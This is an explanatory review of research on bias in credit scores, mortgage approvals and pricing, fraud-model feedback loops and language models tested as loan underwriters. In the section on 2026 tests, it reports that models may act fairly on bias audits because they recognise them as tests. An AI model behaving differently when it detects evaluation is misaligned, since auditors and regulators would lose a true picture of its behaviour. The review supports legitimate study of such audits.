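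The main measure of accuracy was the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen person who kept up their payments has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and coin flips have an AUC of 0.5. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0 was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants.

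To test whether the scoring model caused the gap in accuracy, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using logistic regression and two machine-learning methods based on decision trees. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or when they reweighted the training data so that small groups counted as much as large ones.

The contents of the credit files mattered far more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage, both of which were more common among minority and low-income applicants. These differences explained about half of the gap in accuracy. Most of the rest came from people who had never defaulted.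 First defaults may be harder to predict in groups with less stable earnings, and a longer credit file would not necessarily make them easier to predict.

Blattner and Nelson then estimated the effect of errors in credit scores by modelling a lender that combines the score with other information. They found that the errors in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants' errors. If minority applicants' scores were as precise as other applicants' scores, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, from about 35%, closing about half of the gap between the groups. Nearly half of this increase would come from approving people whom the lender now refuses but would approve if it knew their true risk.

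The approval rate for low-income applicants also started at about 35% but would rise by only 0.8 points. The paper's headline claim, that equal precision could roughly halve approval gaps for disadvantaged groups, therefore fits minority applicants much better than low-income ones. The estimates also depend on simplifying assumptions, such as normally distributed errors, and leave out interest rates.

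In the same model, the gap in mistaken refusals would be wider if lenders relied on the credit score alone, so the other information they use about applicants already helps. This is a reason to have staff look more closely at applicants with uncertain scores. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cautions that groups with noisier records would then probably face more of these reviews, which can be burdensome.

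### Whether more flexible models help

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) examined how machine learning would affect gaps between groups by predicting defaults on US mortgages with logistic regression and with more flexible models. Predictions improved for every group, but they found that black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to flexible models. They expected approvals to rise in all groups, while average interest rates could rise for black and Hispanic borrowers.

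Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations for why switching to a more flexible credit model affects racial groups unequally. The flexible model might infer a borrower's race from other inputs, which they call triangulation, or it might capture real relationships that a simpler model misses. The two can be separated by adding race to the simpler model. If switching to the flexible model still changes the predictions in the same way, triangulation can't be the reason. Fuster and colleagues attributed the unequal effects mainly to the flexible model's ability to capture relationships that the simpler one misses.

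A more flexible model can make a racial group look riskier even if it learns nothing about race. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have small, medium and large debts, and their default rates are 2%, 3% and 10%. A model that can only fit a straight line predicts 1%, 5% and 9%. A flexible model predicts all three rates correctly, which lowers the predicted risk for people with medium debts and raises it for everyone else. A racial group with few members with medium debts would therefore look riskier on average than before.

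Albanesi and Vamossy found that their own model, which combined a neural network and decision trees, predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score. They compared the two using credit files from a panel of one million US households between 2004 and 2016. Their model had an AUC of about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the credit score. Of the people whom the score classed as subprime, 44% defaulted. The new model moved 22% of these people up to "near prime", and only 17% of that group defaulted.

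The new model improved accuracy most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, who more often had thin credit files. One likely reason is that length of credit history and new credit accounted for 13% of the variation in the model's rankings, compared with 25% for the credit score. Some people would lose under the new model, however. Of those the credit score classed as near prime, it moved 38% down to subprime and 28% up to prime.

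This is fairly easy to reconcile with Blattner and Nelson's findings, although Albanesi and Vamossy present it as contrary to them. Blattner and Nelson's models were only about as accurate as VantageScore, so they could not show what a much better model would do. A better model might also help people with thin files the most but still predict less accurately for them than for others. Albanesi and Vamossy's evidence is weaker for race than for age, because they had to infer minority status from census data for anyone they could not match to mortgage records.

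### Recent tests for bias

Bakker and colleagues have much better data on race because they used people's own census answers. In 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 was 719 for white people and 621 for black people. By age 30, 73% of black people and 36% of white people had been at least 90 days late on some account in the previous four years. The most common cause was unpaid bills for services such as phones and electricity. Income differences explained only about 15% of this gap, and income and wealth together at most a third.

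On average, credit scores made black borrowers look safer than they turned out to be. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years. VantageScore's own study found no such miscalibration, but it used the racial make-up of postcodes instead of each person's race. Bakker and colleagues repeated that analysis and concluded that using postcodes was the main reason for the different result.

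Another of their tests gave the opposite result. Among people with the same later repayment record, those from disadvantaged groups had started with lower scores. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that this conflict between tests is unavoidable when groups repay at different rates and predictions are imperfect. The lower starting scores therefore do not prove that the scores are noisier for black borrowers.

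Noise can, however, produce miscalibration by itself. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the best estimate of a person's creditworthiness combines the person's score with the average for their group:

best estimate = (h × score + h₀ × group average) ÷ (h + h₀)

Here h is the precision of the score, which falls as noise increases, and h₀ is larger when members of the group are more alike. If the score gets 80% of the weight, a score of 650 gives an estimate of 664 for someone from a group that averages 719, but 644 for someone whose group averages 621. The estimates move further apart as the score gets noisier. A lender that applied this formula by race would be engaging in disparate treatment, and would mark down every black applicant with a score of 650, including those who would repay.

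*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, estimated the effect of adding race to a lending model. Under the lender's score, which did not use race, black borrowers seemed to receive somewhat lower interest rates than their defaults warranted. Adding race would lower the approval rate for black borrowers by more than 3 percentage points and raise it by about 1 point for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The estimates are based on data from people who had received loans, so they are less reliable for people the lender refused.

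Both studies are evidence against the claim that scores are too harsh on black borrowers as a group. They don't refute Blattner and Nelson, because a score can be too generous to a group on average and still be bad at identifying its good borrowers. Bakker and colleagues also count late payments on any account, so their measure could include someone who ignores a disputed phone bill but never misses a mortgage payment.

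### What alternative data can repair

If the main problem is missing information, lenders could look beyond credit files to "alternative data" such as rent payments, utility bills and bank transactions. A record of rent paid on time would help a lender assess a 23-year-old who has never borrowed.

The economist Marco Di Maggio and co-authors, cited by Caro and colleagues, found that new data can identify prime borrowers among people with subprime scores. They call these borrowers "invisible primes".

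Blattner and Nelson found that the gap in accuracy did not shrink when they gave their models records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that often go unreported to the main bureaus. They note that people who use such loans also tend to be behind on ordinary debts. The extra records may repeat much of what the credit file already contains.

Adding household bills to credit files could help some people and hurt others. The files already contain many unpaid phone and electricity bills, because debt collectors report them, but they often omit bills that people paid on time. Adding only the on-time payments would help reliable payers, while adding complete histories would also include late payments that never reached a collector. Bakker and colleagues' figures suggest that these late payments would be more common among black people and people from poor families, so the average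 gap in scores could widen even as the scores became more accurate.

Bank transactions show wages coming in and rent going out, which lets a lender judge whether an applicant can afford a loan. This data is most useful for people who have an account but little borrowing history. It can't help people without an account, including anyone wrongly refused one because of a fraud model. About 5.4% of US households had no bank account in 2019, according to official figures that Kambara and Luce cite.

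Transactions also reveal things that a lender shouldn't use. A donation to a mosque can indicate a person's religion, and a monthly transfer to relatives in Mexico can indicate national origin. If such payments predicted default, a model could use them as proxies for religion or national origin.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes data in which customers with paid email services defaulted least and those with older, free services defaulted most. A customer's choice of provider may partly be a proxy for age or income. The paper suggests comparing a model that uses such "digital footprint" data with one that uses credit scores, by adding race to each and measuring how much its predictions of repayment improve. The model that improves less is the less discriminatory one by this test.

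Testing a credit model by adding race and measuring how much its predictions improve has a serious weakness. If the model's other inputs already reveal race, adding it would improve the predictions very little. The test could therefore favour the data with the strongest proxies for race. Comparing estimated rates of wrongful refusal between groups would be a more direct check.

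## Group gaps in loan approvals and prices

Most US mortgage lenders must report each application, its outcome and the applicant's race under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). In 2023, these lenders refused conventional home-purchase loans, which have no government insurance, to 16.6% of black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Orrick's *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available* (2026) reports that data on individual applications from 2025 came out in March 2026, but *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) still relies on the 2023 rates by race.

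Over two decades, the difference between the refusal rates for black and white applicants fell from 16.4 to 13.4 percentage points, but lenders went from refusing black applicants 1.8 times as often as white applicants to almost twice as often. NCLC's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) gives refusal rates of 36.5% for black applicants and 20.1% for white applicants in 2004, and 27.4% and 14.0% in the latest year it covers.

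HMDA data can show that lenders refuse a group more often, but they can't count wrongful refusals.

### Refusals before and after adjustment

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) is the most thorough recent attempt to explain the gap. The three Federal Reserve economists analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, using confidential Home Mortgage Disclosure Act data that included credit scores. Lenders had run each application through underwriting software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, government-backed institutions that buy or insure most US mortgages. The software recommends whether to approve a loan and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but lenders can overrule it.

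| Gap compared with white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' refusals, unadjusted | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' refusals, adjusted for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders' refusals, also adjusted for credit score, debts, income and other factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software's negative recommendations, unadjusted | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
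| Software's negative recommendations, adjusted for the same factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The unadjusted gap of 9.1 points doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants differed in ways that matter to lenders. Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, compared with 726 for white applicants. They asked to borrow an average of 91% of the home's value, compared with 83% for white applicants, and their debt payments took up a larger share of their income. A lender that applied the same rule to everyone would have refused a larger share of Black applicants.

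An unadjusted gap can also understate the difference in refusal rates between similar applicants. Asian applicants had higher credit scores than white applicants and wanted to borrow a smaller share of the home's value, so one would expect lenders to refuse them less often. Lenders refused them slightly more often, and adjusting for such differences widens the gap.

### What an adjusted gap leaves out

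An adjusted gap misses any discrimination that has already affected the figures used for the adjustment. Suppose a loan officer counts overtime pay for white applicants but not for black applicants. A white applicant and a black applicant with the same debts and earnings might then have recorded debt payments of 40% and 48% of income, respectively. If the lender refuses anyone above 45%, a researcher who adjusts for the recorded figures will find that the lender followed its rule.

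To test whether lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes more than other borrowers', Bhutta and colleagues compared the incomes borrowers reported in a survey with those lenders had recorded. The shortfall in recorded income was no larger for minority borrowers. But the survey covered only people who had obtained a mortgage, so it missed anyone a lender had refused after understating their income.

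Adjusting for credit scores also assumes that the scores are equally accurate for every group. If they are noisier for minority applicants, as Blattner and Nelson found, a lender that applies them the same way to everyone will refuse more good borrowers in those groups, even though approval rates show no gap after the adjustment.

Other applicants drop out before a lender decides. In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) analysed 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and distinguished four ways an application can fail: the applicant leaves it incomplete or withdraws it, the lender refuses it, or the borrower turns down an approved loan. Bhutta and colleagues excluded incomplete and withdrawn applications, so a lender that kept losing black applicants' paperwork until they gave up would look fair in their study. They did find signs of worse service.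 Black borrowers were more likely than similar white borrowers to have their closing date delayed, and far more likely to have to redo paperwork.

HMDA data also omit everyone who never applies, as NCRC's *A Stagnant Mortgage Market, a Shrinking CRA* (2026) points out. Bhutta and colleagues compared the numbers of credit checks by mortgage lenders and formal applications, and found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority customers more than others. But their credit-check data came from people who already had a mortgage, so the finding is weak evidence about first-time buyers.

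Adjusted gaps can also be too large, because lenders see things that researchers don't, such as an applicant's cash reserves or time in their current job. If minority applicants have smaller reserves on average, the adjusted gap will include some refusals the lender would have made regardless of the applicant's race.

### Underwriting software and the staff who overrule it

If lenders had followed the software exactly, they would have refused 14% of black applicants instead of 18%, and 5% of white applicants instead of 8%. The gap between the groups would have narrowed only slightly, from about 10 percentage points to 9. Most of the gap comes from differences in credit scores, savings and debts, which affect the software's decisions as much as the staff's.

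Lenders' staff seem to contribute little to the gap. Lenders were somewhat more likely to overrule a positive recommendation for a black applicant than for a similar white one, and less likely to overrule a negative one. The adjusted gap of 2 points is a quarter of the roughly 8 points that the economist Alicia Munnell and co-authors found in Boston in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the improvement to better compliance with fair lending laws.

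Bhutta and colleagues also argue that even 2 points overstates unequal treatment. They ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they refused comparable white applicants. The adjusted gap between black and white applicants was 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points at the most lenient third. They infer that strict lenders hold all applicants to extra requirements that the data don't show, and that fewer minority applicants can meet them. In support, they show that stricter lenders' loans had fewer late payments, even among borrowers who looked equally risky on paper.

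Prejudice could produce the same pattern, however. If every lender refused black applicants 25% more often than similar white ones, a lenient lender that refuses 4% of white applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and a strict lender that refuses 16% would have a gap of 4 percentage points.

Hidden risk is also a poor explanation for the gaps affecting Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software rated them almost the same as similar white applicants, so the factors it considers can't explain much of the remaining gap in refusals. Lenders often justified these extra refusals by saying the application was incomplete or they couldn't verify the information. Those reasons may be true, but they may also reflect how much help applicants received with their applications.

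### Refusals and prices at online lenders

Bhutta and colleagues found that the adjusted gap in refusals between black and white applicants was about 3.9 points at fintech lenders, compared with 2.0 points at other lenders. Fintech lenders take applications online and automate much of the process, so one might expect their gap to be smaller if human prejudice were to blame.

An earlier study had reported that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. The working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) estimated that US lenders rejected between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015. NBER, which issued the paper, reported in its summary, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, that lenders that dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants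 about 6% more often than comparable applicants. Lenders that relied on algorithms showed no difference.

Bhutta and colleagues object that the estimates of refusal gaps in this research don't adjust for credit scores and other important factors. In their own data, such factors explained more than three-quarters of the gap between black and white applicants. The estimate of up to 1.3 million discriminatory rejections is therefore probably much too high.

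The evidence on prices is stronger because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take over most of the risk of default and charge the mortgage lender a fee that depends largely on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If the fee is the same for two borrowers, a difference in their interest rates is hard to justify as a charge for extra risk.

In the published version of their paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates than other equally risky borrowers, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimated that these higher rates cost them more than $450 million a year in total. In the 2019 version, they estimated the difference at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for home-purchase loans, or about $9 a month on a 30-year loan of $200,000.

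Automation did not consistently reduce this gap. Fintech lenders' gap was about as large as other lenders' on loans that went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Pricing software can charge one group more even without data on borrowers' race. For instance, it could raise rates in areas with few competing lenders or for customers who seem unlikely to compare offers.

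The size of the price gap is in dispute because a borrower can pay "points", an upfront fee, to get a lower rate. *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown* (Hollier, 2020) reports that Federal Reserve economists found rates 2 to 3 basis points higher for black and Hispanic borrowers, but that these borrowers also paid fewer points, which offset the difference. In data from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of 1 basis point for black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or about $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Upfront fees added another $40 to $80. If these estimates are right, unequal pricing costs the typical minority borrower little, and being refused a loan matters far more.

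*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses data compiled by Hurtado and Sakong, found racial gaps in access to loans even between otherwise identical borrowers who dealt with the same loan officer at the same bank, while gaps in cost were nearly zero overall. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. This is a correlation, and the applications that lenders automate may differ from the rest.

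### Pandemic loans to black-owned firms

The US Paycheck Protection Program lent about $800 billion to small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders processed the applications, but the government set the terms and fully guaranteed the loans. Any gap between groups was therefore unlikely to reflect differences in credit risk.

In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) predicted the owner's race from name and location, much as BISG does, for 4.2 million loans. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech lenders' loans, 6.2% of those from the four largest banks and 3.3% of those from small banks. Fintech lenders made about 17% of all the loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms.

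These shares could simply reflect where people applied, so the researchers also followed some smaller banks that began outsourcing their loan processing to a software company during the program. Black-owned firms received 4.4% of these banks' loans before the change. That share then rose by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for the firms' size, location and type.

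One reason for the effect was the cost of processing. Lenders earned a 5% fee on loans up to $350,000, so a $15,000 loan brought in $750 and a $300,000 loan brought in $15,000. A bank with more applications than its staff could handle had good reason to start with the large ones, and black-owned firms tended to be small. Automation made small loans worth processing. It also seems to have left less room for prejudice, since its effect was larger in areas where surveys and internet searches suggested more hostility to black people.

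The best evidence on approvals comes from about 280,000 completed applications to Lendio, an online marketplace that sent them roughly at random to banks or fintech lenders. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points, or about 12%, less likely to lend to black-owned firms than to other firms, while fintech lenders were equally likely to lend to both.

Chernenko, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Applications or Approvals*, got a different result using a Federal Reserve survey of more than 15,000 small businesses. At banks, applications from black-owned firms were 7.4 percentage points less likely to succeed than those from similar white-owned firms, and at fintech lenders they were 8.4 points less likely. Black-owned firms used fintech lenders more because they applied to them more. They were also less likely to apply to any lender, and those that didn't apply more often said they had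 found the process confusing or missed a deadline.

The two results are compatible if paperwork was the main obstacle. Lendio checked that applications were complete before sending them on, while the survey included people who struggled to supply the right documents. Chernenko and colleagues note that fintech lenders generally had few staff to help such applicants. Automated lenders may therefore treat complete applications equally but do little for people who can't complete one. The random routing makes Howell and colleagues' comparison of lenders more reliable, while the survey better represents firms' experiences and uses the race that owners reported themselves.

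Neither study tests a credit model, because the lenders did not need to predict repayment. The banks in Howell and colleagues' study automated the handling of documents, such as payroll records. One coauthor works for Ocrolus, which automates this kind of work and supplied some of the study's data.

### Staff decisions at a British lender

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), by the economists Will Dobbie, Andres Liberman, Daniel Paravisini and Vikram Pathania, comes closer to measuring wrongful decisions. It examines a lender of expensive consumer loans in the United Kingdom that assigned applications to its staff more or less at random. Because some staff were more lenient than others, the researchers could estimate how profitable marginal applicants were, meaning those whom a lenient employee would approve and a strict one would refuse. Looking only at applicants near the approval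 threshold avoids the problem of infra-marginality.

Among applicants who only just qualified for a loan, immigrants and older people brought in more long-run profit than native-born and younger people, which implies that the staff had held immigrants and older applicants to a higher standard. The bias disappeared when the researchers measured short-run profit, which the lender used to judge its staff. Badly designed targets therefore seem a more likely cause than dislike of immigrants or older people.

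In a simulation, a machine-learning rule that predicted long-run profit removed the bias and made the lender more money. But a rule trained on the short-run measure might have reproduced the staff's higher standard. The study covered a single lender whose customers paid very high rates, so the size of the bias may be different at ordinary banks.

### Language models as underwriters

Researchers have also tested how language models, the technology behind chatbots, judge loan applications that differ in only one trait. The usual starting point is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). They presented each of 1,000 real HMDA applications six times to GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, varying the applicant's race (black or white) and credit score (one of three). The model recommended approving black applicants 8.5 percentage points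 less often than identical white applicants and charging them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants with low scores, the approval gap grew to 13.3 points. Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

The gap was much smaller when race could only be inferred from the application. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in conference slides on the same experiments, report an approval gap of 1.3 points when only the applicant's name differed. When only the city differed, the gap was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Lenders don't tell their underwriting software an applicant's race, so these smaller figures are more relevant to practice. The researchers also found that adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap by 60%.

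Bowen and colleagues argue that the models' use of race probably made little business sense, because black and white borrowers in a separate sample of 1,000 real loans fell behind on payments at similar rates. That sample is too small to settle the question. The estimated rate was 1 percentage point higher for black borrowers, but the margin of error runs from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher.

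#### Tests from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They put 40 names associated with different races and sexes on each of 12 invented credit files, then had the models rate the applications, approve or refuse them, and rank them in groups of four. They did the same for job applications and emergency patients. None of the 36 differences between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If anything, files with black names got higher ratings in lending and hiring, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

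A model may behave well on such tests because it recognizes them. When the researchers showed the models their own rankings of identical files and asked what the request had been for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness. They rarely said this about rankings in which the files also differed in quality, and those rankings showed no significant racial gap either. In lending, however, this version of the test was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. The entire lending test also used only 12 files, and a name is a weak signal of race.

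Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers at the Bank of England, got a similar result with smaller, older models in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with black or white people. They found no gap in approvals with Google's Gemma 3 and repeated their main tests with two other models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

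The same Llama model performed very differently in the test by Agarwal and colleagues, who changed the neighbourhood instead of the name. They took real applications from areas where many black, Hispanic or Asian people lived and made a copy of each with the racial make-up of a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same city region. On average, Llama's refusal rate was 12 percentage points higher for the originals than for the copies. The gap reached 20.6 points for Hispanic areas in New York, where the model refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. The average gaps for the other three models were 8.8, 4.1 and 0.6 points.

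The contrast probably has two causes. Agarwal and colleagues told the models the percentage of minority residents in the area, which is a far more direct signal than a name. They also left out the credit score, which the public HMDA data don't include, so their models had less information about credit risk than those of Tripathy and Buckmann, who provided a score. All the applications in the neighbourhood test also came from people whom real lenders had refused. Many were presumably weak, and Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps among weak applications. The 12-point gap is therefore probably larger than the same model would show with typical applicants and complete files.

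Agarwal and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B, the model with almost no gap in decisions, gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York but only 7.7% for the matched white areas. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often in black areas of Georgia, even though the application contained none. An applicant who receives such a reason can't tell what to fix, and a test that counts only approvals would miss the problem.

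Instructions to be fair worked less well here than in Bowen and colleagues' study. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The researchers sent their instructions in a format the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the effect. In any case, a lender would do better to remove the neighbourhood data than to ask a model to ignore it.

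#### How closely the tests resemble real lending

None of these set-ups resembles a known lending system. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf language models for underwriting. Tripathy and Buckmann note that such models usually predict default less well than established credit models when the data are in tables. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops had adopted generative AI for credit or fraud decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure that 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, but this covers AI of any kind.

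Lenders are more likely to use language models to read documents, answer customers' questions or turn text into inputs for a credit model. A model that extracts income from payslips receives the applicant's name and address, even if the credit model doesn't. If it missed overtime pay more often for some groups, the credit decision would rely on incomes that were too low, and researchers who adjusted for recorded income would miss the resulting gap. A more useful experiment would give the model payslips that differ only in the name and compare the incomes it records.

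## How refusals affect later models and household wealth

A wrongful refusal can lead to further refusals, because lenders train new models on the results of old decisions. A lender discovers a wrongful approval when the payments stop, but it never learns that a refusal was wrong, because there is no loan to repay. Lenders therefore tend to correct errors that are too generous, but can leave overly harsh ones in place for years.

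### Learning only from accepted applicants

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than a year. Its next model trains on data that contain no such people, so the data can't show that the rule was wrong. Testing the new model on past customers doesn't help, because they all passed the old rule. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that such a test also makes the model look more accurate than it will be among all applicants.

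The damage from selective labels depends on how the lender made its earlier decisions. In the easier case, those decisions depended only on details that the new model also sees. With X for those details,

P(accepted given X and outcome) = P(accepted given X)

Refused people would then have repaid as often as accepted people with the same details. A model such as logistic regression can in principle apply what it learned from accepted people to refused people, though its predictions are guesses for kinds of people the lender never accepted.

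In the harder case, the decisions also depended on something missing from the data. For instance, staff may have turned down people with court judgments against them even when their scores were good. Accepted and refused people with identical records then differ in a way the model can't account for. This is probably common, since staff at US mortgage lenders regularly overrule their underwriting software.

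A refusal also affects the applicant's own credit file. If a bank refuses a 23-year-old a first credit card, there are no payments to report, so the file is just as thin a year later. A lender may therefore refuse someone because a thin file makes the score unreliable, and that refusal may keep the score unreliable.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid and adding those estimates to the training data. The simplest method scores refused applicants with the existing model and labels everyone below some cutoff a defaulter. If the model is wrong about a certain kind of person, the next model is trained on those wrong labels.

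Another method, called parcelling, divides refused applicants into bands by score and assumes that they would default somewhat more often than accepted people in the same band. Suppose 10% of the accepted people in a band defaulted, and the lender assumes a rate of 15% for the 1,000 people it refused. It then labels 150 of them defaulters at random. If only 10% would actually have defaulted, the lender has labelled 50 too many, and most of the excess will fall on whichever group it refused most.

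Reweighting invents no outcomes. It gives each accepted person a weight of

share of all applicants with these details ÷ share of accepted applicants with these details

If renters are 40% of applicants but only 20% of accepted applicants, reweighting counts each accepted renter twice. This can't help with groups the lender never accepts, because they have no accepted members to reweight.

Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious method that labels only some refused applicants and uses one model to label them and another to score new applicants. They tested it on unusually good data, from a lender that had approved some loans at random. Even so, they concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve credit models. Estimating a model's performance among all applicants, including refused ones, was more useful. Using these estimates to decide how many people to accept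 raised profit by about 8%. But a more profitable acceptance rate doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups.

### Treating a flag as proof of fraud

Fraud models are open to a worse error. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that banks commonly record a blocked application as fraud and train the next model on it, even though they can't see whether it would have led to fraud.

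The earlier example of 100,000 applications shows how much this can distort the data. The model flagged 4% of honest younger applicants and 9% of honest older ones. Suppose 1% of applications in each age group are fraudulent, and the bank eventually discovers every fraud it let through.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Actual frauds | 800 | 200 |
| Honest people flagged | 3,168 | 1,782 |
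| Total recorded as fraud | 3,968 | 1,982 |
| Actual fraud rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Recorded fraud rate | 5.0% | 9.9% |

Older people now seem twice as likely to be fraudsters, though the actual rates are equal. About 83% of the people labeled as fraudsters in the bank's records are honest.

Pombal and colleagues tested the effect of such false labels in their experiment with invented groups on real applications. They started with two groups of equal size and equal fraud rates. In the training data only, they then relabelled randomly chosen honest members of group A as fraudsters until A's recorded fraud rate was double B's. This left the true labels in place for testing the models. The models wrongly flagged honest people in A more often than in B, and the gap was wider than when A really had twice as much fraud. The false labels made A look more fraudulent and also made its real fraudsters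 harder to tell from its honest members.

In the reverse experiment, group A really had twice B's fraud rate, and the researchers relabelled some of A's frauds as honest until the recorded rates matched. The models then tended to flag honest people at similar rates in both groups and to catch similar shares of the fraud. This only weakly supports altering records on purpose, since hiding the group label had worked just as well for these groups. But it does imply that a bank's mistakes can help a group by accident, for example if the bank misses some of the fraud committed in the names of the group's members.

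Both experiments used randomly chosen false labels, whereas a real model's false labels fall on people who already look suspicious. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* is more realistic in this respect, because it let a model generate its own false labels. The researchers trained a model on real applications to a large bank, recorded everyone it flagged as a fraudster, retrained it with another month of data, and repeated the process. Each time, they set the threshold so that the model would flag 5% of the people recorded as honest. By the fourth and final round, the model was flagging 30% of older applicants who were in fact honest, up from 8% in the first. The bank would still have believed its overall false positive rate was 5%.

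The bank's figure stays at 5% because the bank stops counting people as honest applicants once it has flagged them. The next model learns to flag people like them, then flags some of the remaining honest people to fill its 5% allowance. Suppose each new model flags everyone who resembles those flagged before, plus 8% of the other honest older applicants. After four rounds, the share of honest older applicants flagged would be 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%, which is close to what the researchers found.

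Standard remedies did not solve the problem. Even with a separate threshold for each age group, set to equalize the recorded false positive rates, the gap between the real rates still tended to grow. Discarding older data made the bank's estimate more accurate but widened the gap between age groups.

The simulation is a worst case, since nobody the model flagged had a chance to prove their innocence. At real banks, investigators follow up some alerts and clear some of the people involved. How far a real model drifts will depend on how many flagged people the bank clears and whether it then corrects its records.

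### The same refusal at every bank

A wrongful refusal does the most harm when other banks make the same mistake. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one decision-maker. One reason monocultures arise, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organizations can afford to build their own systems. Banks buy fraud scores from the same vendors and credit files from the same bureaus. Account-screening databases can also pass one bank's suspicion directly to another.

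Suppose an honest person applies to five banks, each of which wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of refusals per person | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Refused by at least one bank | 22.6% | 5% |
| Refused by all five banks | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 20 |

The five banks make the same number of mistakes whether their errors are independent or identical. Independent errors inconvenience many people, but almost everyone still gets an account. When the errors are identical, most people never notice a problem, but one honest person in twenty can't open an account at any of the banks.

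Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this concentration by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share one would expect if failures were independent:

concentration = P(refused by all) ÷ [P(refused by bank 1) × … × P(refused by bank 5)]

In this example, the ratio is 1 for independent errors and 160,000 for identical ones. Real banks fall in between, but even a small share of common errors raises the ratio a lot. If half of each bank's errors came from a common source, such as a mistake in a shared database, every bank would refuse about one honest person in forty.

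Correlation between banks' errors also changes how many people a gap between groups affects. Jesus and colleagues' results imply false positive rates of about 11% for older applicants and 3% for younger ones. If five banks had those rates and made independent errors, all five would refuse about 1 in 62,000 honest older people and 1 in 41 million honest younger people. The ratio between the groups would be very large, but few people would be affected. If the banks made identical errors, all five would refuse about 11% of honest older people and 3% of honest younger people.

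#### Evidence from hiring

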